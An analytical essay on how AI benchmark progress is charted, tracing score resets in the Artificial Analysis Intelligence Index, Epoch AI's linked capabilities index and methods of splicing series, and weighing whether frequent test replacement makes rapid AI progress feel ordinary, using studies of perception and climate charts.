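A second way to chart progress is to keep the old tests, giving each its own line and using human performance as a common reference point. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) includes an influential chart of this kind, with the first score on every benchmark set at −1 and the human score at 0. Kiela and colleagues wrote that machine-learning models had once taken decades to pass estimates of human performance on a benchmark but now routinely did so within a few years.

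Douwe Kiela and three co-authors spelled out the calculation when they updated the chart in 2023, in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a post for the company Contextual AI. If *X* is a new result, *H* the human score and *S* the starting score, the plotted value is

(*X* − *H*) / |*S* − *H*|.

The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. If that was 40% and people score 90%, a system that scores 65% appears at −0.5, halfway between the starting score and human performance.

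In the stylised example, the method produces three identical lines. If people score 90% on each test, every line starts at −1 and reaches 0 after 21 months. If ability rises twice as fast, the lines reach 0 in half the time, so this chart shows a change of pace that the height of the sawtooth does not reflect.

The steepness of the lines also depends on the tests. If the best system scored 50% instead of 4.5% when a new test was published, ability would need to grow by only 11 points instead of 26 to match people. The line would look more than twice as steep at the same pace of progress. The test's slope, or how sharply scores rise with ability, matters too. With an opening score of 4.5% and a human score of 90%, systems improving by 15 points a year would reach the human level in about 20 months on a test as steep as ARC-AGI, and in more than four years on one as shallow as WeirdML.

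So a chart on which newer lines look steeper is only partial evidence that AI progress has accelerated. But effects as large as those in these examples would not easily make decades look like a few years, so some of the change in the 2021 chart is probably real. Kiela and colleagues attribute it to more computing power and better algorithms.

The pattern did not hold for every new benchmark. In the 2023 update, the lines for newer language benchmarks were slightly less steep than those for GLUE and SuperGLUE, though still far steeper than those for much older tests. Kiela and his co-authors give two reasons. Researchers had responded to the saturation of GLUE and SuperGLUE by writing much harder tests. They had also begun to test models with only a few worked examples, or none, instead of training them for each task, which made progress appear slower.

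Kiela and colleagues drew the chart to argue that fixed benchmarks were failing, because models that beat the human score still made mistakes on simple examples. But by 2023, according to the update, scientists and publications were citing it as evidence that AI progress was accelerating.

As a remedy, Kiela and colleagues proposed Dynabench, a platform on which people write examples that the best current model gets wrong. It starts from ANLI, an earlier collection of such examples, in which a system has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models that scored above 90% on older tests of the same task could not exceed 50% on the second and third rounds of ANLI. Continually collecting such examples resets the test, so the published score would stay low however fast the models improved. Kiela and colleagues suggested measuring how often people manage to fool the model instead.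 In the later rounds of ANLI, crowd workers succeeded less than one time in ten. That rate falls as models improve, so it keeps some information about progress, but it also depends on who is trying. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to succeed more often than crowd workers.

A later version of the chart, Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, uses the 2023 data and places the starting score at −100. It also replaces benchmark names with names of abilities, so GSM8K becomes "Math problem-solving" and MMLU becomes "General knowledge tests". When the "Math problem-solving" line reaches zero, a reader could easily conclude that AI has caught up with people at math in general, but GSM8K contains only grade-school word problems. The data end in 2023, before many of the harder tests existed.

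The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), plots 11 benchmarks from 2012 to 2025. It shows each year's best score as a percentage of the human score, so the lines no longer share a starting height. The report describes performance on SWE-bench Verified as rising from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. Elsewhere it gives scores of about 76% and 77% for two leading models from autumn 2025, so the figure of nearly 100% is presumably a share of the human baseline. A reader could mistake it for an almost perfect score on a test where, according to OpenAI's audit, legitimate solutions could earn at most about 84%.

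All the versions hide how hard the tests are relative to each other. In the stylised example, the three lines reach the human level at abilities of about 141, 171 and 201, but at the same height on the chart. The newest kind of test, made of unsolved problems, does not fit on the chart. The human score on FrontierMath Erdős is zero by construction, so GPT-6 Astra's first score of 3% would appear above the human line on the day of publication, and dividing by the human score, as Stanford HAI does, would be impossible.

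### One linked line

The third drawing plots ability. In the stylised example, it is a straight line that rises from 114.7 to 204.7 over six years, or over three years if progress is twice as fast. The resets disappear, and the line's slope shows the pace of progress whatever tests the publisher chose.

But researchers can't observe ability directly, so they estimate it along with the tests' difficulties and slopes, using systems that took several of the same tests. Epoch AI's capabilities index is one such line. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 126.2, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162.5. The best non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year, and the best reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, by about 14. In an earlier analysis that divided the data by date, Epoch AI found gains of about 8 points a year before April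 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Systems would take five years to cross a 30-point gap between tests at 6 points a year, and just over two years at 14, so the teeth on a sawtooth chart would have become narrower but no taller.

The linked line also changes the impression left by FrontierMath Tier 4. The score doubled between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, which are 5.5 points apart on the index. It then made its biggest jump, 50 points, with Claude Fable 5, partly because of the corrected problems, but Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.4 Pro by only 3.9 points on the index. The 90% ranges for these two models overlap, so the index estimates are too uncertain to show that progress slowed, but they don't show a surge either.

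Without the resets, a trend can be extended into the future, which makes little sense for a sawtooth. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, fitted to models released up to June 2026, gives 168.6 for late November 2026, with a 90% range from about 165 to 175. The frontier has since reached 174, near the top of that range, according to Globaia, a site that redraws the index.

A linked line lacks the concrete meaning of the other two drawings. Epoch AI says that an index value has no meaning in isolation, and readers can't tell from Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 which problems it can solve or how it compares with people. A single ability number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

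The line is also less precise than it looks. GPT-4's 90% range runs from about 121 to 130, more than a year's progress at the pace of that period. Epoch AI estimates all the values together, so new results can shift the scores of old models whose own data have not changed. Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, four points below the figure in Epoch AI's September data. The two scores may refer to different releases of GPT-4, but re-estimation could also move the start of the line.

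## An index rebased in public: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The best score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index was 73 in December 2025 and 65 in November 2026, although the best models improved a great deal in between. Artificial Analysis, an independent company, runs the same tests on language models from many developers and publishes a weighted average of the results on a scale from 0 to 100. According to VentureBeat, developers and companies that buy AI services watch its rankings closely. The company has changed the tests and weights many times, and enough old figures survive to trace a real sawtooth like the stylised one in the previous section.

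### From version 1.0 to version 5.0.1

Versions 1.0 to 1.3 ran from January 2024 to 10 February 2025. The table starts with version 2.0, whose seven tests appear in Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025). The table also omits four small releases (4.1.1, 4.3.1, 4.3.2 and 5.0.1) that mainly changed the grading.

| Version | Start | Tests in | Tests out |
|---|---|---|---|
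| 2.0 | 11 February 2025 | MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles), SciCode (scientific programming), AIME 2024 and MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | |
| 2.1 | 5 August 2025 | IFBench (following instructions), AIME 2025 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 |
| 2.2 | 6 August 2025 | AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | |
| 3.0 | 2 September 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line work), τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support) | |
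| 4.0 | January 2026 | GDPval-AA (office documents), AA-Omniscience (factual recall without guessing), CritPt (research-level physics) | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 |
| 4.1 | 16 June 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking, GDPval-AA v2 | The earlier versions of these three, IFBench |
| 4.2 | 4 September 2026 | AA-Briefcase (long business projects), GDP.pdf (questions on long professional documents) | GPQA Diamond |
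| 4.3 | 7 September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
| 5.0 | 27 October 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0 (software changes), Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, a hard subset of CritPt v2 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt |

By the end of October 2026, none of the seven tests from February 2025 remained in its original form. The closest was HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam with 1,000 questions. Version 2.0 consisted mostly of short-answer exam questions, while much of version 5.0 requires a model to complete a piece of work, such as a software change that a project's maintainers would accept. Scores from the two versions therefore measure partly different abilities.

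Artificial Analysis has released new versions of the index more often over time, though the trend is uneven, since version 2.1 lasted a single day. The first series lasted 13 months, the second less than seven and the third about four. The fourth lasted almost ten months, but the company changed the index's tests three times during it, the last two times three days apart. The company's history lists four releases between February and September 2025 and nine in 2026.

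Saturation explains part of this turnover. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that before the January 2026 change Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 90.1% on MMLU-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 96.9% on AIME 2025. The article adds that these scores may be partly due to test questions in the models' training data. Artificial Analysis (2026) also gave saturation as its reason for removing IFBench in June and GPQA Diamond in September.

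Artificial Analysis also wanted to make the index harder to game, so it has put more weight on tests whose tasks or answers are private. Such tests made up 20% of the index in version 4.1, 40% in 4.2, 45% in 4.3 and 60% in 5.0. The company wanted tasks closer to real work as well.

Artificial Analysis removed some tests from the index long before models were forecast to saturate them. In the summer of 2026 datamager, a writer on Substack, estimated when the best models would pass 90% on each test then in the index. The forecast was about October for Terminal-Bench 2.1, early 2027 for AA-LCR and CritPt, and after 2028 for τ³-Banking and SciCode. By the end of October 2026 Artificial Analysis had removed or replaced all five. If the forecast was roughly right, the removal of a test doesn't always mean that AI had mastered it.

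CritPt may have been saturating faster than datamager expected. When its second version was released with 70 questions, seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis (2026) left those 30 out of the index and kept the other 40. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the 40. If it had also solved the other 30, it would have scored 84% on the full set, so the exclusion alone could have lowered its score by 12 points.

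### Holding updates back, then bringing them forward

Four companies launched leading models within eight days in July 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). A new version of the Index during these launches would have made it hard to compare the new models with one another and with older ones. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had "deliberately held back updates to keep the Index stable" through the recent launches.

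Keeping the index stable was making it less useful for ranking. In July the top three models came from three different companies and were only three points apart. By September, Artificial Analysis had decided that AI was moving too quickly to wait for version 5, which it had been preparing for months. It brought some of the planned changes forward in version 4.2 and more in version 4.3, which the changelog on Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* dates to 7 September.

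GPT-6 Astra arrived just as this policy changed. Artificial Analysis published its evaluation of the model on 3 September, under version 4.1.1, and moved to version 4.2 the next day. GPT-6 Astra led its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by four points on version 4.2 and by six, 53 to 47, on version 4.3, which followed three days later. About two of those six points came from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes up a tenth of the index and on which GPT-6 Astra scored 19 percentage points higher.

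### The frontier score as published

The next table gives the best score on the index at several dates, using the version current at the time. Each score is for the highest effort setting that Artificial Analysis reported. The setting can change a score substantially; for example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 5.0 at maximum effort but 35 at low effort.

| Date | Version | Leading model | Frontier score |
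|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3.0 | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 73 |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 51 |
| Early June 2026 | 4.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 |
| 16 June 2026 | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| August 2026 | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| 7 September 2026 | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| 27 October 2026 | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| November 2026 | 5.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |

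Sources differ slightly on the top version 4.0 score in January. VentureBeat reported that top models scored 50 or below, while DeepLearning.AI gave GPT-5.2 a score of 51. The articles also report different GDPval-AA results for GPT-5.2, so they probably used data from different days. The calculations below use 51 because DeepLearning.AI specified the model and its setting.

When Artificial Analysis announced version 4.1, Claude Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable, and the best model people could use, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 56. If the frontier score counts only available models, the June drop was about nine points instead of five.

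The frontier score rose within each version, by 14 points in about five months on version 4.0 and by seven points in a few weeks on version 5.0. The successive peaks of 73, 64.9, 63, 53 and 65 show no such rise. A reader who checked only in December 2025 and November 2026 would conclude that the best AI had become slightly worse. A similar drop puzzled datamager, who found a top score of 69 in August 2025 and 61 a year later.

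### The same models before and after a reset

The clearest evidence that the index caused these drops comes from models scored both before and after a change. The figures for version 3.0 come from AIgazine, and the January figures for version 4.0 come from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The version 4.0 scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a snapshot taken on 7 June. Claude Fable 5 came out two days later, and Artificial Analysis put it nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model, in line with the 64.9 in the table. The September scores come from Artificial Analysis's announcement of version 4.3.

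| Change of version | Model | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 4.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 | −25 |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 73 | 51 | −22 |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | −21 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | −5 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | −11 |
| 4.1 to 4.3 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
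| 4.1 to 4.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| 4.1.1 to 4.3 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| 4.3 to 5.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |

Random variation can't explain these differences. Based on repeated runs of some models, Artificial Analysis estimates a 95% margin of less than one point either way for an index score. In January the three leaders' scores fell by 30% to 34%, which is consistent with datamager's estimate that one version change moved published scores by about 30% on average.

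The losses also differed between models, so resets changed the apparent gaps between them. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shared first place on version 3.0. On version 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro was third, behind Claude Opus 4.5, which it had led by three points on version 3.0. In June, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from about four points behind Claude Opus 4.8 to ten. The new versions may separate the models more accurately, but someone following the news could take the wider gap to mean that Google had fallen further behind in those nine days.

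MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, had the largest drop. It scored 53.8 in the 7 June snapshot, 42 on version 4.1 and 26 on version 4.3. If all three figures refer to the same setting, its score fell by more than half in exactly three months.

Scores usually drop when the index changes version, but GPT-6 Astra gained four points from the switch to version 5.0. A model's average rises when the new tests suit it better than the old ones did. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science, well above its old average of 53, and the new version halved the weight of GDP.pdf, on which it had scored about 33%. Its lower score on FrontierCode 2.0, 42%, did not cancel these gains.

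The same switch lowered the scores of weaker models. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, scored at least 42 on version 4.3 and 32 on version 5.0. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on the old version and 12 behind on the new one. A harder index can raise the top score while widening the gap between the leader and weaker models.

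### Splicing the series by hand

A reader might try to correct the sawtooth by using models scored on both sides of each reset. GPT-5.2 scored 73 on version 3.0 and 51 on version 4.0. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on version 4.0 and 60 on version 4.1, and Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 and 51 on version 4.3. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 and 57 on version 5.0. Removing these changes leaves the gains within each version.

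| Version | Score at the start | Score at the end | Gain in points | End divided by start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 51 | 64.9 | 13.9 | 1.27 |
| 4.1 and 4.1.1 | 60 | 63 | 3 | 1.05 |
| 4.3 | 51 | 53 | 2 | 1.04 |
| 5.0 | 57 | 65 | 8 | 1.14 |

The simplest splice adds the gains to the old score. Up to version 4.3 this gives 73 + 13.9 + 3 + 2, or about 92 on the scale of version 3.0. We could instead multiply the old score by the ratios, because a model that improves its score by a quarter on a hard test might do the same on an easier one. That gives 73 × 1.27 × 1.05 × 1.04, or about 101, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100.

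Extending the chain to November 2026 gives even less plausible scores. Adding the eight points from version 5.0 gives almost exactly 100, which would mean that Claude Fable 5.2 gets full marks on every question in version 3.0, including any with a faulty answer key. Multiplying gives about 116, which is above the maximum possible score.

Both methods fail because a score of 73 leaves only 27 points of room, so later models can improve on it by a factor of at most 100/73, or 1.37. Each reset gave the leading models new room to improve, and their gains after the resets add up to about 27 points by November, which is all the old scale can hold. This kind of chaining causes less trouble with prices, because a price has no upper limit.

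Adding points gained on one version to a score on another would be unreliable even if the total stayed below 100, because scores rise more slowly near the top of a test's range than in the middle. The 14 points gained on version 4.0 were in the middle, from 51 to 65. The same improvement would have raised a score of 73 on version 3.0 by less, particularly since the best models were already close to the maximum score on tests such as AIME 2025.

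A spliced score stays below 100% if the splice uses the ratio of right to wrong answers. At 73% this ratio is 2.7. On version 4.0 it rose from 1.04 to 1.85, a factor of 1.78, and the later factors are 1.14, 1.08 and 1.40. Multiplying 2.7 by all four factors gives a ratio of about 8.3, which is a score of 89%.

| Method | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding points | 92 | 100 |
| Multiplying scores | 101 | 116 |
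| Multiplying ratios of right to wrong answers | 86 | 89 |

The values in the last row never exceed 100, but this doesn't make them correct. The method behind them treats the index as a single test, although version 3.0 averaged ten tests of very different difficulty. It also treats points from Elo ratings as percentages of right answers, although these ratings come from head-to-head comparisons and Artificial Analysis has re-anchored them more than once. All three methods also assume that one model can represent all the others at a reset.

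The result depends on which model connects the two versions. Adding points puts Claude Fable 5 at 87 on the old scale in June if GPT-5.2 connects versions 3.0 and 4.0, at 90 if Gemini 3 Pro does, and at 86 if Claude Opus 4.5 does. The results differ much more at the switch to version 5.0, where the November score of 65 converts to 61 on version 4.3 using GPT-6 Astra and to at least 75 using GLM-5.3.

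Running the newest models on all ten tests from version 3.0 would show which splice comes closest. Artificial Analysis still ran IFBench on new models after dropping it from the index, but it has retired MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 from its active reporting. Even a complete set of results would mainly show how close the models are to a perfect score, since scores on several of the ten tests were already near the maximum in December 2025.

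### Where the drops can still be seen

Few of these drops appear on Artificial Analysis's own website because the company rescores current models and replaces the old figures when it changes the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in August that all model results on the site now used version 4.1.1. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, and the largest change was a 2.7-point rise for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The July article took the same approach to history, discussing who had led the index since late 2022 although version 4.1 was only a month old.

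The series is restated, so visitors to the site see no sudden falls. The site no longer displays old leaderboards, and datamager had to recover them from the Internet Archive.

The drops are still visible in dated articles because nobody updates their scores. In July, Artificial Analysis reported a score of 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best model. In September, it reported 53 for the successor, GPT-6 Astra. Someone who read only these two articles would think the new model was six points worse, although it scored six points higher than Sol on version 4.3.

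Other websites copy the scores and can leave out the information needed to interpret them. The MEO Advisors table has a date but no version number in its heading, and its scores were out of date nine days later. By contrast, Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of language model designs, keeps the scores for versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 apart, dates each snapshot, and warns that differences between versions may come from the tests as well as from the models.

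On 2 November, six days after version 5.0 came out, Raschka's gallery held 87 models with a page on Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a total score on the new version. The rest had to wait for new runs or keep old scores that should not be compared with the new ones, so a restated chart drawn that week would have had far fewer models than one drawn in October. Some totals are also estimates that Artificial Analysis publishes before it finishes its own evaluation.

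Alongside version 5.0, Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index, a separate measure of change over time that places models on one continuous scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that Epoch AI also uses for its capabilities index. On Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the charts of progress over time use the Progress Index, while those ranking today's leading models still use the Intelligence Index.

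## Whether resets make rapid progress feel ordinary

Someone comparing news stories about the Artificial Analysis index could have read that the best model scored 73 in December 2025 and about 50 a month later. No published experiment or survey appears to have directly tested the second and third links of the claim, that people take a low score on a new test as progress beginning again and that this makes rapid progress feel ordinary to them. The evidence below therefore comes from studies of related questions.

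### What people infer from a score

*Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) describes an experiment that rewarded participants for accurate beliefs about what an AI could do. Participants relied heavily on how hard a task seemed for people when predicting whether the AI would succeed at it. The proposed explanation is that people reason about AI as they do about each other, treating each result as a sign of general ability and expecting an AI to struggle where a person would.

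If readers judge benchmarks this way, a low starting score matters less on some tests than on others. A score of 3% on unsolved Erdős problems should hardly lower anyone's opinion of AI, because no human had solved them either, while failing at something a child can do should lower it a lot. Replacement tests usually consist of expert material, so this counts somewhat against the second link, at least among readers who know what the test contains. Readers who see only the score can't take the test's difficulty into account.

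People who work with benchmarks may instead mistake a drop in scores after a reset for a fault in the model. *More than Marketing* (2024) reports interviews with benchmark users in research, product development and policy, who treated relative scores as warnings more often than as encouragement. One described colleagues who investigated why a number had got worse and found that they had made an error. That habit is sensible while the test stays the same, but it would mislead people when an index has just changed its tests. Another interviewee had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product because of a benchmark, so even a misreading might have little effect on decisions.

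Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) is a political science survey experiment with 2,440 US adults on how messages about different AI timelines affect views of workplace automation. But a timeline is a forecast of when something will happen, and a person can accept one without having any view of how quickly models are saturating benchmarks.

### The case for normalization

VentureBeat's coverage of version 4.0 of the index in January 2026 shows how a low score on a new test can be taken as evidence that AI has far to go. One of the new tests was CritPt, a set of 71 physics problems modelled on entry-level research projects. GPT-5.2 led with 11.5%, or about eight problems. The article also covered the removal of the saturated tests, but it called the CritPt results "sobering" and presented them as showing how far AI remained from true scientific reasoning.

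By the end of October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed CritPt as one of 14 "legacy evaluations", next to MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-6 Astra had scored 72% on the hard part of CritPt's second version. A reader who remembered the 11.5% and never saw the later figures would still think AI can't do research physics. Under the normalization hypothesis, this happens repeatedly. Models' failures get attention when a test is new, people stop discussing the test once models can pass it, and they forget how badly earlier models did.

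Some headlines make strong results sound weak even without a low score. In June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level mathematics problems, which Howlett (2026) reported under the headline *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Eleven months earlier, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 had been about 5%. The two tests are only loosely comparable, but a C– suggests mediocre work, and readers can't tell from the grade that the result would have been astonishing a year before.

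The summary of Sandle's article about Humanity's Last Exam, published the same week, begins with a warning against the "temptation" to take success on established tests as a sign of human-level thinking. The warning is reasonable, since a test covers much less than human thinking does. But writers can repeat it whenever the tests change, however much AI has improved, and readers who keep hearing it may learn to discount AI's latest achievements.

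The difficulty of a test can change how capable AI seems, even when the trend is the same. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Science Says AI Isn't as Smart as You (Think)* compares a well-known chart of AI overtaking people on older tests with a chart of average scores on harder ones. According to the commentary, AI looks less smart on the second chart, though both show it steadily improving.

These examples make the normalization hypothesis plausible, but they would look the same if readers ignored the framing completely.

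### The case that resets make progress vivid

The opposing hypothesis is that people remember the tests that saturated. A test has a name and a publication date, so its saturation can be news when another small rise on a smooth line can't. This could be especially true if the test has a boastful name. If Humanity's Last Exam saturated within two or three years of its publication, many people who had never read a question from it would understand that AI had progressed faster than expected. That hasn't happened yet, since the best score in September 2026 was 65%. FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated 14 months after its launch, and 量子位 announced in its headline that the last high wall of AI mathematics had collapsed.

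A reset can also excite people directly. In January, VentureBeat quoted a commenter who reacted to the new index by predicting that the next models would leave the current ones far behind and that "by the end of the year the singularity will be undeniable". VentureBeat's own writer found the same announcement sobering.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many highly visible benchmarks mislead the public into thinking that AI systems are becoming increasingly human-like. If so, the succession of tests exaggerates progress rather than making it feel ordinary. However, neither the paper nor the examples on the other side include measurements of what the public believes.

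A linked line may not be the more alarming picture either. In the stylised example it is perfectly straight, which can look like business as usual, whereas a list of solved tests that grows every few months may not. The disagreement is about what people remember. Resets should dull the sense of progress in people who remember the latest low score and sharpen it in those who remember the list of solved tests. Both could happen, depending on how closely each person follows the subject.

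### Evidence from weather and climate charts

The best evidence that people can get used to a large change comes from research on the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the tweets about the weather and compared local temperatures with that week's 1981–1990 average. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud cover and the number of Twitter users.

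Unusual temperatures drew more tweets about the weather, but the effect wore off. People in counties that had been colder than their old average for more than five years in a row no longer found the cold worth remarking on. Moore and colleagues estimate that people base their idea of normal weather on what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, and most of all on the last two to four of those years. The mood of tweets on other subjects stayed just as negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people still suffered from the weather after they stopped remarking on it.

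This supports the general idea behind the third link, that rapid change can come to seem normal, but it doesn't support the claim that resets are the cause. People got used to temperatures measured on one unchanging scale, which suggests that they could get used to a linked line too.

Whether progress feels ordinary also depends on how fast people adjust. Suppose a person's idea of normal AI lags the present by *L* years on average, and ability rises by *r* points a year. The best current system will then always seem *r* × *L* points better than normal. At the stylised 15 points a year, a lag of four years, roughly the lag implied by the weather data, gives a gap of 60 points. That is enough to take a system from under 1% to over 99% on a test with a slope of 0.2. Warming is different because a few years of it is small compared with the ordinary variation between years. When Moore and colleagues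 applied the shifting baseline to climate projections for this century, about a quarter of years still felt cooler than normal. If people adjusted to AI with the same lag, progress at its present pace would go on seeming remarkable. For it to feel ordinary, they would have to adjust within months.

Experiments on climate charts support the opposing hypothesis. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) told nearly 800 participants about a fictional town where people traditionally skated on the lake in winter. One group saw a graph of the town's winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers write in *Informing the Boiling Frog*, on Springer Nature Communities, that they generated the two sets of data with matching correlations over time, so that neither showed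 a stronger trend.

The group that saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for the temperature group, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. With data from real lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. Across the main experiments, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.54. In a follow-up with about 400 people, 73% of those who saw the lake data said they saw a point where the pattern changed, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. In both groups, the people who saw such a point rated the impact higher.

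A record of tests as solved or unsolved resembles the lake graph, so the experiment suggests that a list of solved tests would make progress seem larger than a smooth line does. The experiment is weaker evidence about the sawtooth. The lake graph changes in one direction, from usually frozen to usually open, whereas the sudden shifts in a sawtooth are drops, and a viewer could notice every one and conclude that AI had got worse. Participants also saw 80 years of data at once, while most people meet benchmark scores one at a time. According to Springer Nature Communities, emotional connection may also explain part of the effect. For most people, the saturation of a mathematics test means nothing comparable to losing skating when a lake stops freezing.

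Striking events may also have small, narrow effects. In *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, 1,605 respondents compared the severity of weather problems in 2022 with that in earlier years. Each record heat day in their area raised their rating of excessive daytime heat by about 0.008 points on a five-point scale, so ten such days would add less than a tenth of a point. The estimated effect on belief in climate change was even smaller and indistinguishable from zero. If benchmark saturation works the same way, a saturated mathematics test might change what people think about AI and mathematics without changing their view of AI in general.

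### Whether solved tasks stop counting

According to an old observation in AI research, often called the AI effect, people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a computer has it. This would strengthen the case that resets make rapid progress feel ordinary. Saturated tests would drop out of the news, and people shown a list of them later would not be impressed.

Santoro and Monin (2023) measured something related, under the same name, in five studies with 5,111 participants. They first sorted human attributes into those people thought AI shared, such as logic and language, and those people thought only humans had, such as personality and beliefs. In the experiments, some participants read an article about advances in AI, while others read about an unrelated subject, such as trees, or read nothing. All then rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

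Participants who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than other participants did. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they did not rate the shared attributes as less essential, although this was also predicted, so the devaluation that the old observation describes did not appear. Instead, emphasis shifted towards whatever AI can't do, which resembles the way coverage moves on to the next test that AI fails.

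The studies can't settle the question for benchmarks, because an attribute can be essential to being human without being a sign of intelligence. Participants also read about AI only once, and before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the two researchers ask whether people who now use these tools every day still feel threatened by advances in AI, but they don't answer the question.

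### Other reasons for a muted reaction

It isn't clear that the public reaction is muted. In a poll of 1,007 likely US voters for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 78% preferred mandatory standards for the most advanced AI to no regulation, and 63% preferred an outright ban to no regulation. The institute is an advocacy group, and a choice between two policies doesn't measure how much people care about either. A 2023 Sentience Institute survey found that 49% of US respondents thought AI development was too fast and 2.5% thought it too slow. Neither poll suggests a calm public, but they used different questions, so they can't show whether concern has grown or faded.

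Some evidence suggests that surprise at AI progress is fading. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. Posts predicting future capabilities and posts about how language models represent knowledge both became much rarer. Among requests for help, the share asking for guidance or how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% to 26%, while the share complaining that it didn't work as expected rose from 17% to 32%. Dai and colleagues conclude that users now take future improvements for granted.

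This is the closest thing to a measurement of normalization in AI, and it suggests that the cause is everyday use, not benchmarks. The forum's members are also younger, more often male and better educated than the public. However, their posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT rose steadily after May 2024, and privacy concerns grew. As with the weather, people can comment less on one aspect of a change while remaining concerned, or becoming more concerned, about its effects.

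Reactions to particular products can outweigh any effect of benchmarks. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, classified the sentiment of Reddit posts about AI models from a collection of 668,063 posts. The share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. For Anthropic's models, it fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27%, while the share of positive posts rose from about 20% to 35%. Both companies' models faced much the same succession of tests, so resets can't explain the opposite trends. Rahimzadeh and colleagues point to factors such as the success of Anthropic's programming tool and the backlash when OpenAI replaced a popular model with GPT-5.

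Frequent releases could make progress feel slow on any chart. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. After another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. At 15 points a year, the gain over seven weeks is two points, too small to notice. At the same pace, the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, a gap noted in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, would bring more than 40 points. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* gives this as the reason progress has felt slower, with many small steps adding up to a large change.

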